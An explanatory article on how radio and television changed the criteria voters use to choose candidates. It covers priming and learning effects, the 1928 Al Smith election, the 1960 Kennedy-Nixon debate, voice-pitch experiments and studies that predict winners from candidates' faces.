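# How radio, television and social media changed the criteria voters use, and what AI chatbots might change

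## What does it mean for a medium to change how voters choose?

Radio reached a mass audience in the 1920s and 1930s, television in the 1950s and 1960s, and social media around 2010. Each became a main source of political news for many people. Observers claimed that radio led elections to reward politicians with good voices, television those with good looks, and social media those with a talent for getting attention. Chatbots and AI search summaries now answer voters' questions about candidates, which raises the question of whether they will also change the sort of politician elections reward.

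A medium changes how voters choose when it changes their *criteria*, the considerations on which they compare candidates. The media can influence an election without doing this. For example, a newspaper that convinces its readers that the mayor takes bribes has influenced an election, but those readers may already have cared just as much about honesty.

Political scientists usually begin with party, policy and the candidates themselves. A set of lecture notes, MIT's *Vote Choice*, ranks them in that order and adds shortcuts that need little information, such as whether a candidate already holds office. A fuller list has seven entries:

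- party
- policy, meaning how closely a candidate's positions match the voter's own
- past performance, such as the state of the economy under the present government
- candidate traits, the personal qualities that voters attribute to a politician, such as competence, integrity or warmth
- appearance, including voice
- group identity, such as a shared religion, class or region
- chance of winning, which leads some people to desert a favourite who seems bound to lose

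The entries overlap. A party label carries a good deal of information about policy, and a voter may guess at competence from a face.

### Weights and ratings

The simplest model of the choice is a sum. A voter gives each candidate a rating on every criterion, say from 0 to 1, and gives every criterion a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. A candidate's score is then

score = (weight₁ × rating₁) + (weight₂ × rating₂) + … over all the criteria,

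and the voter picks the candidate with the highest score. The *criterion weight* expresses how much a given difference on one criterion moves the choice.

Suppose a voter judges candidates only on policy and personality, and rates candidate A 0.8 on policy and 0.3 on personality, and candidate B 0.5 and 0.8. If the voter gives policy a weight of 0.7 and personality 0.3, A scores 0.56 + 0.09 = 0.65 and B scores 0.35 + 0.24 = 0.59, so the voter chooses A. With equal weights, A scores 0.55 and B scores 0.65, so the voter chooses B, even though their opinion of both candidates has not changed. If w is the policy weight, A's lead is 0.8w − 0.5, so the voter chooses A when w is above 0.625 and B when it is below.

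Election results are a poor gauge of how much weight voters give to policy and personality. A voter's policy weight can fall from 0.95 to 0.7 without changing their vote for A, while a drop from 0.63 to 0.62 is enough to switch a voter to B. Weights also matter only where the candidates differ. If A and B had the same personality rating, personality would give voters no reason to choose one over the other, however much weight they gave it.

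Few people do this calculation when they vote. It requires them to decide, for example, how much agreement on abortion makes up for disagreement on foreign policy, and people tend to avoid such trade-offs. Lau and Redlawsk (2001), in *Advantages and Disadvantages of Cognitive Heuristics in Political Decision Making*, tracked people's use of five common shortcuts in a mock presidential campaign and disputed the assumption that shortcuts improve a voter's decisions. The model can still roughly describe many voters who use shortcuts. For example, someone who always votes for the same party has a weight near 1 on party.

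### Three routes to a different winner

A new medium can turn a victory for A into a victory for B's side without changing the weights. In the table below, each row after the first changes one thing in the example.

| What changes | Policy weight | Score for A | Score for A's opponent | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.59 | A |
| The voter comes to care more about personality | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.65 | B |
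| The voter comes to believe that B is closer on policy (0.6 instead of 0.5) | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.66 | B |
| B's party nominates C instead, who rates 0.55 on policy and 0.95 on personality | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.67 | C |

*Priming* is a change in criterion weights caused by what a message or medium brings to mind. The term comes from *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs* (1982). In it, Iyengar, Peters and Kinder suggested that news which dwells on some problems and ignores others may "alter the standards by which people evaluate government." They paid residents of New Haven, Connecticut, to watch secretly edited recordings of the evening news on four consecutive days. In the larger of their two experiments, they added stories on one problem to each group's broadcasts (weaknesses in American defence, pollution or inflation) and cut stories on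 the other two. A day after the last broadcast, the participants rated Jimmy Carter, who had just left the presidency, on each problem and overall.

Among those who had watched the defence stories, Carter's defence rating correlated .88 with his overall rating, against .53 among the rest. The corresponding figures were .63 and .42 for pollution, and .63 and .39 for inflation, all adjusted for party loyalty. These gaps are large, but the groups were tiny. The larger experiment had 44 participants and the smaller one 28, and no group had more than 15. In the smaller experiment, the defence rating of those who watched the defence stories correlated more strongly with Carter's overall rating (.59 against .38) but, contrary to expectation, much more weakly with his perceived competence (.03 against .58). Participants in both experiments were rating Carter, not choosing between candidates.

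A *learning effect* is a change in what voters believe about the candidates, while the weight they give each criterion stays the same. It covers the newspaper readers who find out about the mayor's bribes, and also television viewers who see a candidate's face and take it as evidence of competence. These viewers may give competence as much weight as before but judge it on different evidence.

The medium can also change who runs and how they campaign. If party officials believe that television favours good performers, they will pick good performers, whether or not the belief is true. *Image that Matters* (Garzia, Ferreira da Silva and De Angelis, 2019) quotes a claim from earlier research that television manner has become one of the main tests for a new party leader. Voters can then elect such leaders without changing how they choose, because the parties have changed which candidates are on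 offer. A campaign built around a leader also gives voters new information and a new emphasis, so it can itself cause learning and priming.

### Why surveys struggle to tell the routes apart

Most of the evidence on media and voting comes from surveys, in which researchers ask people what they think of the candidates, how they voted and where they get their news. Researchers then have to infer how much weight voters gave to personality from the statistical association between ratings and votes, which can mislead in several ways.

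Voters credit good traits to candidates they already like. For example, a voter who would back B's party regardless might rate B's personality 0.8 and A's 0.3 because B is "our" candidate. In a survey of thousands of such voters, personality ratings would predict votes extremely well even though personality had no weight in their choices. The MIT notes describe a standard account of voting, the "funnel of causality", in which party loyalty shapes opinions of the candidates. To address this problem, researchers estimate the *leader effect*, the influence of a voter's opinion of a party leader on the vote with party loyalty and policy views held constant. This corrects for the party loyalty that the survey measured, but not for unmeasured reasons a voter might like a leader.

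The same difficulty affects the Carter experiments. Priming predicts a tighter link between defence ratings and overall ratings, but the link would also tighten if viewers who already disliked Carter marked him down on defence once the news gave them a reason. Political scientists call this second effect *projection*. Random assignment does not rule it out, because participants gave their ratings after watching the broadcasts. In *Priming Under Fire*, Hart and Middleton (2014) used a survey experiment to test priming against projection and found that opinion on the specific issue drove the overall verdict, as priming requires.

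*Learning and Opinion Change, Not Priming* (Lenz, 2009) raised a more damaging objection. It re-examined four supposed cases of priming with panel data, which come from surveys that interview the same people more than once. With a panel, a researcher can test whether the opinions people held before a campaign raised an issue predict the vote better afterwards. If they do, the issue's weight has grown. If only the later opinions fit the vote, people have probably changed their opinions to match a choice they had already made. Lenz concluded that priming on policy questions is very rare, and that voters instead learn where the parties stand and then adopt the position of the side they already favour. In the terms of the model, the favourite's policy rating rises to match the vote, which would look like a surge in policy voting in a survey taken only once.

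Matthews (2017), in *Issue Priming Revisited*, replied that Lenz's analyses had largely left out the people most open to influence, those who at some point in the panel did not name a major party as their choice. With them included, data from six national elections showed clear priming. Both results can be right, since voters whose choice is fixed have little room to change how they weigh their criteria. Tesler (2015), in *Priming Predispositions and Changing Policy Positions*, instead distinguishes between types of attitude. Attention to settled attitudes, especially those acquired early in life, tends to prime them, while attention to loosely held views tends to change the views themselves. On that account, a medium should more easily raise the weight voters give to party or group identity than the weight they give to a new policy dispute, on which most people will adopt an opinion instead.

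All of this concerns policy issues. For party leaders, the better evidence comes from the Netherlands. *Party leaders in the media and voting behavior* (Takens, Kleinnijenhuis and colleagues, 2015) combined an analysis of news content in the 2010 election campaign with a panel of 11 survey waves. Voters who met more leader-centred coverage gave more weight to their opinion of the leaders, and less to their opinion of the parties and to agreement on issues. The result held after controlling for learning and projection. This is much stronger evidence than a single survey, though it covers one campaign, and the voters chose their own news.

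That last point is the problem of *selection*. Audiences choose their media, so the users of two media differ before either has had any effect. Garzia and colleagues pooled 48 election studies from 13 West European countries, from 1982 to 2016, and found that leader ratings predicted the vote more strongly among people who followed politics more on television than in newspapers. Most daily newspaper readers also watched television news every day, but only a little over a third of daily viewers also read a paper every day. Educated and politically interested people tend to use more sources, so the television-centred group includes fewer of them. The researchers adjusted for education and political interest, but could not adjust for a taste for personalities that might lead someone to prefer television. The same objection applies to the familiar story that television viewers thought Kennedy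 won the 1960 debate with Nixon while radio listeners thought Nixon won, since people who still relied on radio by then may have leaned towards Nixon anyway.

Experiments address selection bias by assigning people to a medium. Conjoint experiments, which ask people to choose between invented candidates with randomly varied attributes, can directly estimate the weight people give each attribute. But experiments last minutes or days, while the historical claim is about decades. Iyengar and colleagues found effects 24 hours after the last broadcast and said they did not know how long the effects would last.

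### Personalisation, and what else changed

The long-run claim that individual politicians have gained weight relative to parties and policies is usually called *personalisation*. Garzia, Ferreira da Silva and De Angelis (2021) point out in *Leaders without Partisans* that showing leaders sway votes today is not enough to establish this, because they may have swayed just as many in the past.

Rahat and Sheafer, in *The Personalization(s) of Politics*, separate personalisation in institutions, such as the adoption of party primaries, from personalisation in media coverage and in the behaviour of politicians and voters. Only a change in voters' behaviour bears directly on how much weight voters give each criterion, and researchers who mix the types end up arguing about different things. Rahat and Sheafer give the example of two studies of American campaign coverage. Wattenberg found about two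 mentions of candidates for each mention of a party in the 1950s, and about five by 1980. Sigelman and Bullock counted references to candidates' traits between 1888 and 1988 and found no personalisation. Journalists can write more about candidates and less about parties without writing more about candidates' traits, and neither count measures how readers responded.

Parties and electorates were also changing in the decades when television spread. In their foreword to *Leaders without Partisans*, Russell Dalton and Martin Wattenberg show that party identification, the sense of attachment to a particular party, trended downward in all 17 affluent democracies they examined. They attribute this to better education, fewer union members and churchgoers, less deference to authority, and political information that is easier to get from the media. In the model, a fall in the party weight is enough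 to raise the other weights. Suppose a voter weighs party at 0.5, policy at 0.3 and personality at 0.2. If the party weight falls to 0.2 and the other two stay in the same ratio to each other, policy rises to 0.48 and personality to 0.32. Both increases could happen without any influence from television.

Institutions may have changed before the media did. Rahat and Sheafer studied Israel from 1949 to 2003 and found that parties opened up their candidate selection before press coverage shifted from parties to individuals, and that politicians then began to act more individually, for instance by sponsoring more of their own bills. They propose that institutional change led to media change, which changed how politicians behaved and then how voters did. The evidence comes from one country, and the last step is a hypothesis. By contrast, Ian McAllister argued in 2007 that trends in political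 communication had become so pervasive "that they dwarf all other explanations". Garzia and colleagues name both the loss of party loyalty and media change as main drivers, and leave open whether the media caused the personalisation of politics or the reverse. Gideon Rahat and Ofer Kenig compared countries and found only a moderate link between the decline of parties and the growth of personalisation, according to a summary of their book by the European Consortium for Political Research (ECPR). Falling party loyalty therefore seems to be at most part of the explanation.

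Better survey data would help settle the question, but for television it came too late. European national election studies did not ask how often people followed political news in the media until the 1980s, when most households in western Europe already had a television set.

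## What did radio change?

Regular polling of American voters began in the mid-1930s, when most homes already had a radio, so there are no regular polls on how voters judged candidates before they could hear them at home. The evidence on radio's effects comes from press comment, listeners' letters, laboratory experiments and later statistical work, most of it American.

Before radio, most people knew a presidential candidate through print. Many nineteenth-century American newspapers openly backed a party and printed speeches at length, so readers got a candidate's words along with the party's opinion of them. Only people who went to a rally or met a campaign train heard the candidate speak. *Radio, Television and American Politics* (Chester, 1969) recounts that President Woodrow Wilson travelled 8,000 miles by train in 1919 to argue for the League of Nations, and that the strain contributed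 to his physical breakdown.

A politician's voice already mattered in speeches to live audiences. In January 1929 Franklin Roosevelt, then governor of New York, said that American politics had passed from an age of "silver tongues" through an age of newspapers into an age of radio. On that view, radio was new in carrying the voice to people who would otherwise have read the speech.

### From the platform to the living room

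In November 1920 a Pittsburgh station broadcast the presidential election results, in what Chester calls the first scheduled and advertised radio programme in America. By 1928 radio could reach about 40 million people, up from a few million in 1924. *The Psychology of Radio* (Cantril and Allport, 1935) reports that 70 per cent of homes had a set in January 1935. Ownership was 93 per cent in the largest cities, 34 per cent in rural homes and 24 per cent in Mississippi. In a Gallup poll cited in *Radio's Impact on New Deal Spending* (Strömberg, 1999), 52 per cent of voters named radio as their main source of information on the 1940 campaign, and 38 per cent named newspapers.

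Radio required politicians to speak differently. Warren Harding, president from 1921 to 1923, was at his best before a crowd, and *The New York Times* observed that the microphone worried him. His successor, Calvin Coolidge, told a senator that he could not make a rousing speech but had "a good radio voice". In 1924 Bliss Albro, a Republican adviser, recommended a new type of sentence for broadcasting and a limit of ten minutes, or preferably five. In the party's 1928 campaign, local figures such as butchers and grocers gave five-minute talks on 30 topics over 174 stations. Chester thinks that short speeches became the rule only with television. Still, while Herbert Lehman was governor of New York in the 1930s, Time's *Radio Campaigning* reported that shrewd campaigners now took lessons in radio technique instead of oratory.

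Roosevelt became the model of the radio politician. After he took office in 1933, he gave "fireside chats", informal broadcasts that mostly reported to the public on what the government was doing. Commentators admired the sense of intimacy he created, his emphasis on key words and his ability to make complicated matters seem simple. His predecessor, Herbert Hoover, made 95 broadcasts as president, almost as many as the 104 Roosevelt made in his first term. But of 21 Hoover broadcasts in one collection of his papers, 12 were little more than greetings to organizations such as the YMCA. The two men differed in what they said as well as in how they sounded, so the comparison cannot show how much Roosevelt's voice contributed to his success on the radio.

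Radio also brought in new kinds of candidates. John Brinkley, a Kansas broadcaster famous for his "goat gland" operations, narrowly lost a race for governor in 1930. Henry Field, who owned a radio station, beat a sitting senator in the 1932 Iowa primary, and W. Lee O'Daniel, a former flour salesman, used radio to transform campaigning for governor in Texas. These anecdotes suggest that a broadcaster's fame could substitute for a career in the party, but Chester lists the winners people remembered, and there is no count of the broadcasters who ran and did poorly. The parties did not consistently pick good radio speakers for president. The Republicans nominated Hoover twice and then, in 1936, Alfred Landon, whom Chester rates as an even worse radio speaker.

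### Al Smith's accent

In 1928 Hoover beat Al Smith, the Democratic governor of New York, by 444 electoral votes to 87. Smith came from the East Side of Manhattan, and said "raddio" for radio and "foist" for first. Within months, some people in broadcasting credited the result to the candidates' voices. Radio Record's *Radio and Elections* (1929) printed a letter from Edgar Felix, the American consultant to New Zealand's broadcasting company. Felix wrote that "many" believed voice quality had been "the vital factor in determining the vote". He himself thought Smith's tone and pronunciation had convinced most of the public that he was unfit for office. Felix gave no figures, and had a professional interest in the power of radio.

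Some listeners disliked Smith's accent. *Again, Raddio*, a letter Becker wrote to *Time* during the campaign, mentions a Connecticut reader who admitted that pronunciations like "poisonal" had prejudiced him against Smith. Becker, a lifelong Republican, had also heard Smith say "foist" in a speech, but he hoped the accent would not decide the election and pointed out that Coolidge's Yankee twang had done him little harm in 1924.

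Professional observers disagreed about which candidate radio helped. One journalist who watched both candidates visit Boston called radio Hoover's best friend, because it made a poor platform speaker effective and cancelled Smith's advantage with crowds. An analyst for *The New York Times* heard Smith's personality in every broadcast and thought that Hoover's lacked warmth. Chester guesses that Smith's accent may have helped him in the big northern cities and probably hurt him in the South and the countryside.

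The southern half of that guess is doubtful. In 1933, according to Cantril, only 5 per cent of farmers south of the Mason–Dixon line owned a radio, compared with 45 per cent in the North and Far West. The share is unlikely to have been much higher in 1928. Some farmers will have listened at a neighbour's house, but most of the rural South probably never heard Smith speak. Many southerners had other reasons to reject him, since he was a Catholic who opposed Prohibition.

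Voters who heard Smith also learned something about him from his accent. History Matters' *I Will Not Be Influenced in Appointments*, an introduction to a recording of his acceptance speech, says that the accent reinforced existing worries and prejudices about him. A listener who distrusted big-city Catholics could more clearly identify Smith as one after hearing him. That listener would have learned about Smith's group identity, rather than giving more weight to a candidate's voice.

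Later elections provide a few rough tests of whether a good radio manner won votes. The party that spent more on radio lost in 1928, 1932, 1936 and 1940. Thomas Dewey, a strong radio speaker, lost to Roosevelt in 1944 and to Harry Truman, who began as a mediocre one, in 1948. If radio skill had mattered much, Dewey should have done better against Truman than against Roosevelt, but his share of the popular vote was no higher. This comparison is only a hint, because too much else had changed between the two elections, including the end of the war and the change of president.

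### What listeners hear in a voice

In 1933 a radio commentator wrote that Roosevelt's voice revealed his sincerity, kindness, courage and "abounding happiness". Cantril objected that listeners had already read about these qualities in newspapers and biographies, so Roosevelt's reputation might have shaped what they heard. The same could apply to Hoover, who was well known as an engineer. In a July 1932 *New York Times* article, transcribed in Infospigot's *On and Off the Campaign Trail*, a manager at the Columbia Broadcasting System described Hoover's voice as typical of an engineer.

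Cantril and Allport tested the idea with unfamiliar voices. They ran ten experiments at Harvard and at a Boston radio station, with 24 male readers and 655 listeners. In each experiment, three men took turns reading the same text, by an author such as Dickens. Listeners matched each voice to one of three descriptions of, for example, an occupation, a political preference or a degree of assertiveness. Random guessing would have been correct a third of the time.

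Listeners judging speakers by voice alone did statistically significantly better than chance in 45 per cent of the comparisons. In another 9 per cent they did significantly worse than chance, which means they shared a wrong idea. They took a South African psychologist with an English accent for a professor of English, and a businessman with a calm voice for a teacher. In one experiment 71 per cent correctly identified the artist, but most of them also wrongly thought he was markedly submissive and had a light complexion. Cantril concluded that listeners agreed with one another more often than they were right, because they shared stereotypes of how a poet or a politician sounds.

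A politician with the right sort of voice could therefore gain an unearned reputation for competence or strength. But the experiments measured only listeners' impressions, not votes. The speakers were also untrained, so Cantril warned against applying the results incautiously to professional broadcasters. Radio did not make voices unusually revealing either, since listeners were about 7 percentage points more accurate when the same kinds of speakers read from behind a curtain in the room.

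In another of the Harvard experiments, 95 per cent of 80 listeners said they preferred male announcers. When five men and five women read various texts, listeners rated the men higher on political material and news, and the women higher on poetry. Cantril attributed much of the preference to prejudice. The experiment did not test candidates, but if listeners applied the same preference to them, radio would have added to the obstacles that women in politics already faced.

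Modern researchers have played people recorded voices and asked which they would vote for, usually after altering one feature of the voice. Tigue, Borak and colleagues (2012) played participants pairs of unfamiliar men's voices speaking a neutral sentence, and participants preferred to vote for the lower-pitched voice. In *Perceptions of Competence, Strength, and Age Influence Voters to Select Leaders* (2015), Klofstad, Anderson and Nowicki ran a larger test with 803 American adults. They recorded five men and five women saying "I urge you to vote for me this November", then used software to make a higher-pitched and a lower-pitched version of each recording. Participants heard both versions and chose between them.

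Participants chose the lower of two male voices about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if they had no preference. Men chose the lower of two female voices 67 per cent of the time, and women 76 per cent. Participants also tended to judge the lower voice stronger, older and more competent. Since the two versions came from the same speaker saying the same words, pitch must have caused the difference. But participants had nothing else to go on, and a criterion with a tiny weight can decide every choice when the candidates are equal on all the others.

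The preference for lower-pitched voices may also depend on the country. *Voter responses to female candidates' voice pitch* (Bowern, Kage and colleagues, 2023) found no systematic preference for lower-pitched women among Japanese voters. Damann, Knox and Lucas criticise average pitch as a coarse measure of speech because it leaves out emphasis and intonation, the qualities for which commentators praised Roosevelt.

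Cinar and Kıbrıs (2023), in *Persistence of voice pitch bias against policy differences*, came closest to measuring a criterion weight. In their online experiment candidates differed in policy as well as pitch, and they estimated how large a policy difference it took to cancel the advantage of the lower voice. In the weighted-sum model, the two balance when

policy gap = (voice weight ÷ policy weight) × voice gap.

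If voters give voice a weight of 0.1 and policy a weight of 0.5, a candidate whose lower voice is rated 0.3 higher gains 0.03, which a policy advantage of 0.06 offsets. Cinar and Kıbrıs found that a lower voice helped more in contests between men, but that it took a larger policy difference to cancel the advantage in contests between women. This may be because a given policy difference moved fewer votes when both candidates were women.

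Faces seem to matter more than voices when people have both. *Looks and Sounds Like a Winner* (2017) paired competent-looking and incompetent-looking faces with higher and lower voices, and found that the face had nearly three times as much influence as the voice. Radio removed the face, so the voice may have had more influence there. This is an inference, because the experiment had no sound-only condition.

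Klofstad found that candidates with lower voices won a larger share of the vote against male opponents in the 2012 US House elections, after adjusting for campaign spending, incumbency and the politics of the district. Against female opponents, candidates with higher voices did better. In Scientific American's *Sounds Like a Winner*, the researchers thought that a voice was unlikely to override a voter's views on policy and party.

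### Spending, turnout and persuasion

Economists and sociologists have studied the political effects of radio with much larger samples, but they measured other things. Strömberg looked at the Federal Emergency Relief programme, which distributed $3.6 billion between 1933 and 1935. State governors divided the money among counties, and the 1930 census had recorded how many households in each county owned a radio. Strömberg's model assumes that governors wanted votes. The return on promising a voter an extra dollar is then proportional to

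chance of hearing the promise × chance of voting × chance of being close to undecided × value of the dollar to the voter.

If radio raises the chance of hearing the promise from 0.3 to 0.6, the return doubles.

Across roughly 3,000 counties, each extra percentage point of households with a radio was associated with 0.62 per cent more relief money, after adjusting for income, unemployment, education and other differences. Of this, 0.55 was a direct association and 0.07 came through turnout, which was about a tenth of a percentage point higher for each extra point of radio ownership. Counties with more radios tended to be richer and so to need less relief, which makes the result harder to attribute to wealth. But they may also have differed in ways the census did not measure, such as how well organised their local politics were. *Radio's Impact on Public Spending* (Strömberg, 2004), the published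 version, reports the same main finding.

The turnout result gives some support to a guess in *Radio and the Election*, a 1928 newspaper article, that radio was responsible for much of that year's huge voter registration. The spending result bears only indirectly on voters' criteria. If governors were right that listeners would reward them for relief money, radio made votes depend more on what politicians delivered. That could be a learning effect alone, since people who had always cared about relief could now find out who had provided it. Strömberg observed what governors spent and inferred how voters responded from the model.

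In the best-known study of an American campaign in the radio era, Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet repeatedly interviewed a panel of voters in Erie County, Ohio, through the 1940 election. They concluded that the campaign converted few of them and mostly reinforced choices they had already made. According to Chester, radio was a more important source of political information there than newspapers, which he thinks partly explains why Roosevelt could win with most of the press against him. But the study measured media use and persuasion, and people's reports of which source mattered most to them say little about whether that source changed how they judged the candidates. Polls from the same period found that Roosevelt's listeners were disproportionately people who already supported him, so simply comparing listeners with non-listeners would have exaggerated his persuasive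 power.

*Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compares areas with more and less access to radio. While the Weimar government was broadcasting political news favourable to itself, Nazi support grew more slowly in areas with more access. The effect reversed in the last competitive election campaign, after Hitler had become chancellor and the broadcasts had turned pro-Nazi. This is strong evidence that radio could change votes, and that the direction of the change depended on who controlled the broadcasts. In research on modern American talk radio, Pienkny finds that counties more exposed to conservative programmes moved towards the Republicans, and Xiong finds that after 1988 rural areas became more conservative only where exposure to conservative radio was greater.

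These are all studies of persuasion, and vote totals cannot separate learning from priming. To show that radio made voters give more weight to a candidate's voice, researchers would need to compare people who heard a candidate with similar people who read the same words, then check whether the difference persisted when both groups also knew the candidates' parties and policies. None of these studies did that, and the 1928 election, the source of the most famous example, took place before such a survey was possible.

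## Did television lead viewers to judge candidates by looks and personality?

Television let voters see candidates as well as hear them. About 11 per cent of American households had a set in 1950 and about 88 per cent in 1960, according to Oxford University Press' *Substance, style, and myth in the Kennedy-Nixon debates*. Politicians disagreed at first about how far to adapt. In the 1952 presidential campaign, Dwight Eisenhower answered questions from ordinary Americans in a series of television advertisements, while his opponent, Adlai Stevenson, refused to appear in any and disliked the idea of selling candidates like soap.

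The belief that television makes people vote on looks comes mainly from one debate, between Kennedy and Nixon in 1960. Experiments and surveys from decades later provide better evidence.

### The 1960 debate

On 26 September 1960 Senator John F. Kennedy and Vice President Richard Nixon met in Chicago for the first televised debate between presidential nominees. About 70 million people watched. Kennedy had rested, wore a dark suit and looked straight into the camera. Nixon had been ill and had lost weight. He wore a loose grey suit and sweated through the drugstore powder an aide had put on his face. Frank Stanton, then president of CBS, said that Nixon "looked like death". According to the familiar story, television viewers thought Kennedy had won and radio listeners thought Nixon had, so Kennedy must have owed his victory to his looks.

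The evidence for a split between viewers and listeners comes from one survey. Sindlinger & Company, a market research firm, questioned more than 2,100 people after the debate, of whom 282 had listened on the radio. Later accounts give different results. Professor Buzzkill's *Kennedy-Nixon Debates in the Election of 1960* (2016) reports that listeners preferred Nixon by 49 per cent to 21, and that viewers were almost evenly divided, with 30 per cent for Kennedy and 29 for Nixon. The Nixon Foundation, relying on the historian David Greenberg, reports that listeners preferred Nixon by 43 to 20 and viewers preferred Kennedy by 28 to 19. The second version is probably right, because in 1987 the communication scholars David Vancil and Sue Pendell reported that 178 of the 282 listeners had named a winner. That is 63 per cent, which matches the total of the Foundation's figures for listeners, while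 Professor Buzzkill's add up to 70.

Vancil and Pendell objected that 178 listeners, fewer than four per state, were too few to support any general conclusion. Media Myth Alert's blog post *USA Today invokes Kennedy-Nixon debate myth* (2012) repeats the point with approval. This is the weaker of Vancil and Pendell's criticisms, because about 68 per cent of the 178 picked Nixon. The margin of error for a random sample of that size is about 7 percentage points, so this result would be very unlikely if all listeners had been evenly split.

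The larger problem is that the radio listeners may already have favoured Nixon. By 1960, people without a television were more likely than average to live in the countryside and to be Protestant, and Kennedy was a Catholic from a big city. Sindlinger did not report where its listeners lived, and the comparison did not adjust for which candidate people had favoured beforehand. If two thirds of the listeners already supported Nixon and everyone thought their own candidate had won, Nixon would have won by two to one on the radio even if the candidates had looked alike.

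Reporters at the time saw no clear winner in the first Kennedy-Nixon debate. The *Los Angeles Times* called it a draw, and the *Boston Globe* said a reader could toss a coin. The *Washington Post* called Nixon the smoother performer, and the moderator, Howard K. Smith, later gave him a slight edge. In The Hill's *Revisiting the first presidential debate*, W. Joseph Campbell, a communication professor who also writes Media Myth Alert, found no news report from the time that viewers and listeners disagreed about who won. He traced the idea to an unsourced passage in *The Making of the President*, Theodore White's bestseller on the campaign. Ralph McGill, publisher of the *Atlanta Constitution*, came closest to testing the idea in 1960. He asked some people to listen on the radio and reported that all of them preferred Nixon, but he did not say how many there were or which party they supported.

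Voters as a whole thought Kennedy had done better. In a Gallup poll taken the following week, 43 per cent chose him and 23 per cent chose Nixon, while 29 per cent saw no difference. Yet Media Myth Alert notes that the same poll found no marked shift in voting intentions, with Kennedy ahead by 49 to 46. Kennedy went on to win the popular vote by less than 0.2 percentage points, so even a small effect could have decided the election. In later polls, up to 6 per cent of voters said the four debates had been decisive for them. Such answers are a rough guide at best, and they don't show what about the debates mattered.

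Vancil and Pendell listed six things that could lead someone to pick a debate winner: an existing preference, views on the issues, debating skill, personality (including image), blunders, and what the press said afterwards. Nixon gave viewers some reasons to think he had lost that had little to do with his appearance. Advised to seem less aggressive, he opened by saying that many people could agree with what Kennedy had said, and one columnist joked that he seemed about to endorse the Democratic platform.

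The story affected politics even though the evidence for it was poor. According to Chicago magazine, three days after the debate the *Chicago Daily News* ran a lead article on whether a make-up artist had sabotaged Nixon. No presidential nominees debated on live television again for about 15 years. According to Oxford University Press' account, this was partly because candidates who were ahead, or who did not look good on screen, were cautious.

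### Replaying the debate to students

In *The Power of Television Images* (2003), the political scientist James Druckman made a comparison that the Sindlinger survey could not, randomly assigning people to watch the first 1960 debate or hear only its sound. The participants, mostly undergraduates, knew nothing about the 1960 debates. Druckman first gave them some background on the election and showed them still photographs of both candidates. They filled in questionnaires before and after the debate, and the analysis covered 171 people. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should have differed little in religion, background or political leanings.

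Viewers were significantly more likely than listeners to say that Kennedy had won. Bunk's *How Televising Presidential Debates Changed Everything* reports that viewers also learned more, answering an average of four out of five factual questions correctly, while listeners did worse. Good Authority, a political science blog, gives Druckman's explanation that television holds people's attention better than sound alone. The viewers' higher scores run against a common assumption among critics of television that pictures crowd out substance.

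Druckman also estimated how strongly different opinions of the candidates predicted participants' overall evaluations. These estimates are the experiment's closest measure of how much weight participants gave each criterion.

| Criterion | Weight among viewers | Weight among listeners | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Integrity | 0.38 | −0.14 | 0.52 |
| Agreement on issues | 0.20 | 0.51 | −0.31 |

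Perceived integrity was a statistically significant predictor only for viewers, and agreement on issues only for listeners. Druckman concluded that television images "elevate the importance of perceived personality factors". People usually cite the experiment for this claim about priming.

The claim depends on whether the two groups' weights differ from each other. A weight can be significant in one group and fall short in the other without any significant difference between the two, especially when the groups are small. The calculation that follows is not Druckman's, but it uses the standard errors published in the article:

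z = (weight among viewers − weight among listeners) ÷ √(SE² for viewers + SE² for listeners)

The differences for integrity and agreement on issues are not statistically significant by the usual standard, which requires z to be above 1.96 or below −1.96. For integrity, z is about 1.8. If the true weights were the same, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 7 times in 100. For agreement on issues, z is about 0.8 in size, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 4 times in 10.

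The evidence that viewers relied more on integrity is therefore suggestive, and there is hardly any evidence that they relied less on issues. If the true gap on issues were exactly as large as the estimate, a study would need roughly 1,000 participants, about six times as many, to bring z up to the usual threshold for statistical significance. The size of the integrity gap is also in doubt because listeners gave integrity a negative weight, which taken literally means they marked a candidate down for seeming honest. Their true weight was more likely near zero, in which case the real gap would be about 0.38 instead of 0.52. The weight on leadership, the largest in both groups, hardly differed between them.

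None of this affects the finding that viewers were more likely to call Kennedy the winner, because it comes from directly comparing two randomly assigned groups. But a learning effect could explain that finding. Viewers may have cared about the same things as listeners but thought better of Kennedy, or worse of Nixon, after seeing them. The projection objection to the Carter experiments also applies to the weights, because participants rated the candidates' traits after the debate.

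Some writers have cited Druckman's experiment in support of the 1960 story. Good Authority concluded that the popular account was right after all. The Nixon Foundation was more careful, saying that the pictures may have helped Kennedy but that Nixon had also performed below his best on substance. The experiment makes it more believable that pictures helped Kennedy in 1960, but it cannot confirm that radio listeners thought Nixon had won. Its participants were students four decades later, who had grown up with television and could not vote for either man.

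### Predicting elections from photographs

Psychologists and economists have studied looks by showing people photographs of two opposing candidates, without names or parties, and asking which one looks more competent. They count how often the face that most people chose belonged to the winner. Alexander Todorov and colleagues did this for US Senate and House elections in *Inferences of Competence from Faces Predict Election Outcomes* (2005), and John Antonakis and Olaf Dalgas did it for run-off elections to the French parliament. In both studies the chosen face belonged to the winner in about 70 per cent of races, compared with the half expected from guessing. Lenz and Lawson's *Looking the Part* (2011) also lists appearance effects in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Finland and Germany.

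A 70 per cent success rate in predicting winners from their faces does not mean that looks decided many of those races. Suppose incumbents win 90 of 100 contests, entirely because they are better known, and happen to look more competent than their challengers in 70 of the 100. Picking the more competent-looking candidate would correctly predict about 63 of those 70 contests and about 3 of the other 30, or 66 in total, although nobody voted on looks. In the 2006 US Senate races, the candidate with the better-rated face did tend to be the incumbent (a correlation of 0.56) and to have spent more (0.59).

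Researchers have ruled out some simpler explanations. The pattern holds when both candidates have the same race and gender, when the photographs come from a standard source, and when the raters live in another country and are unlikely to have seen the candidates before. In Finland, voters choose among candidates of the same party, so party loyalty cannot explain why the better-looking ones do well there.

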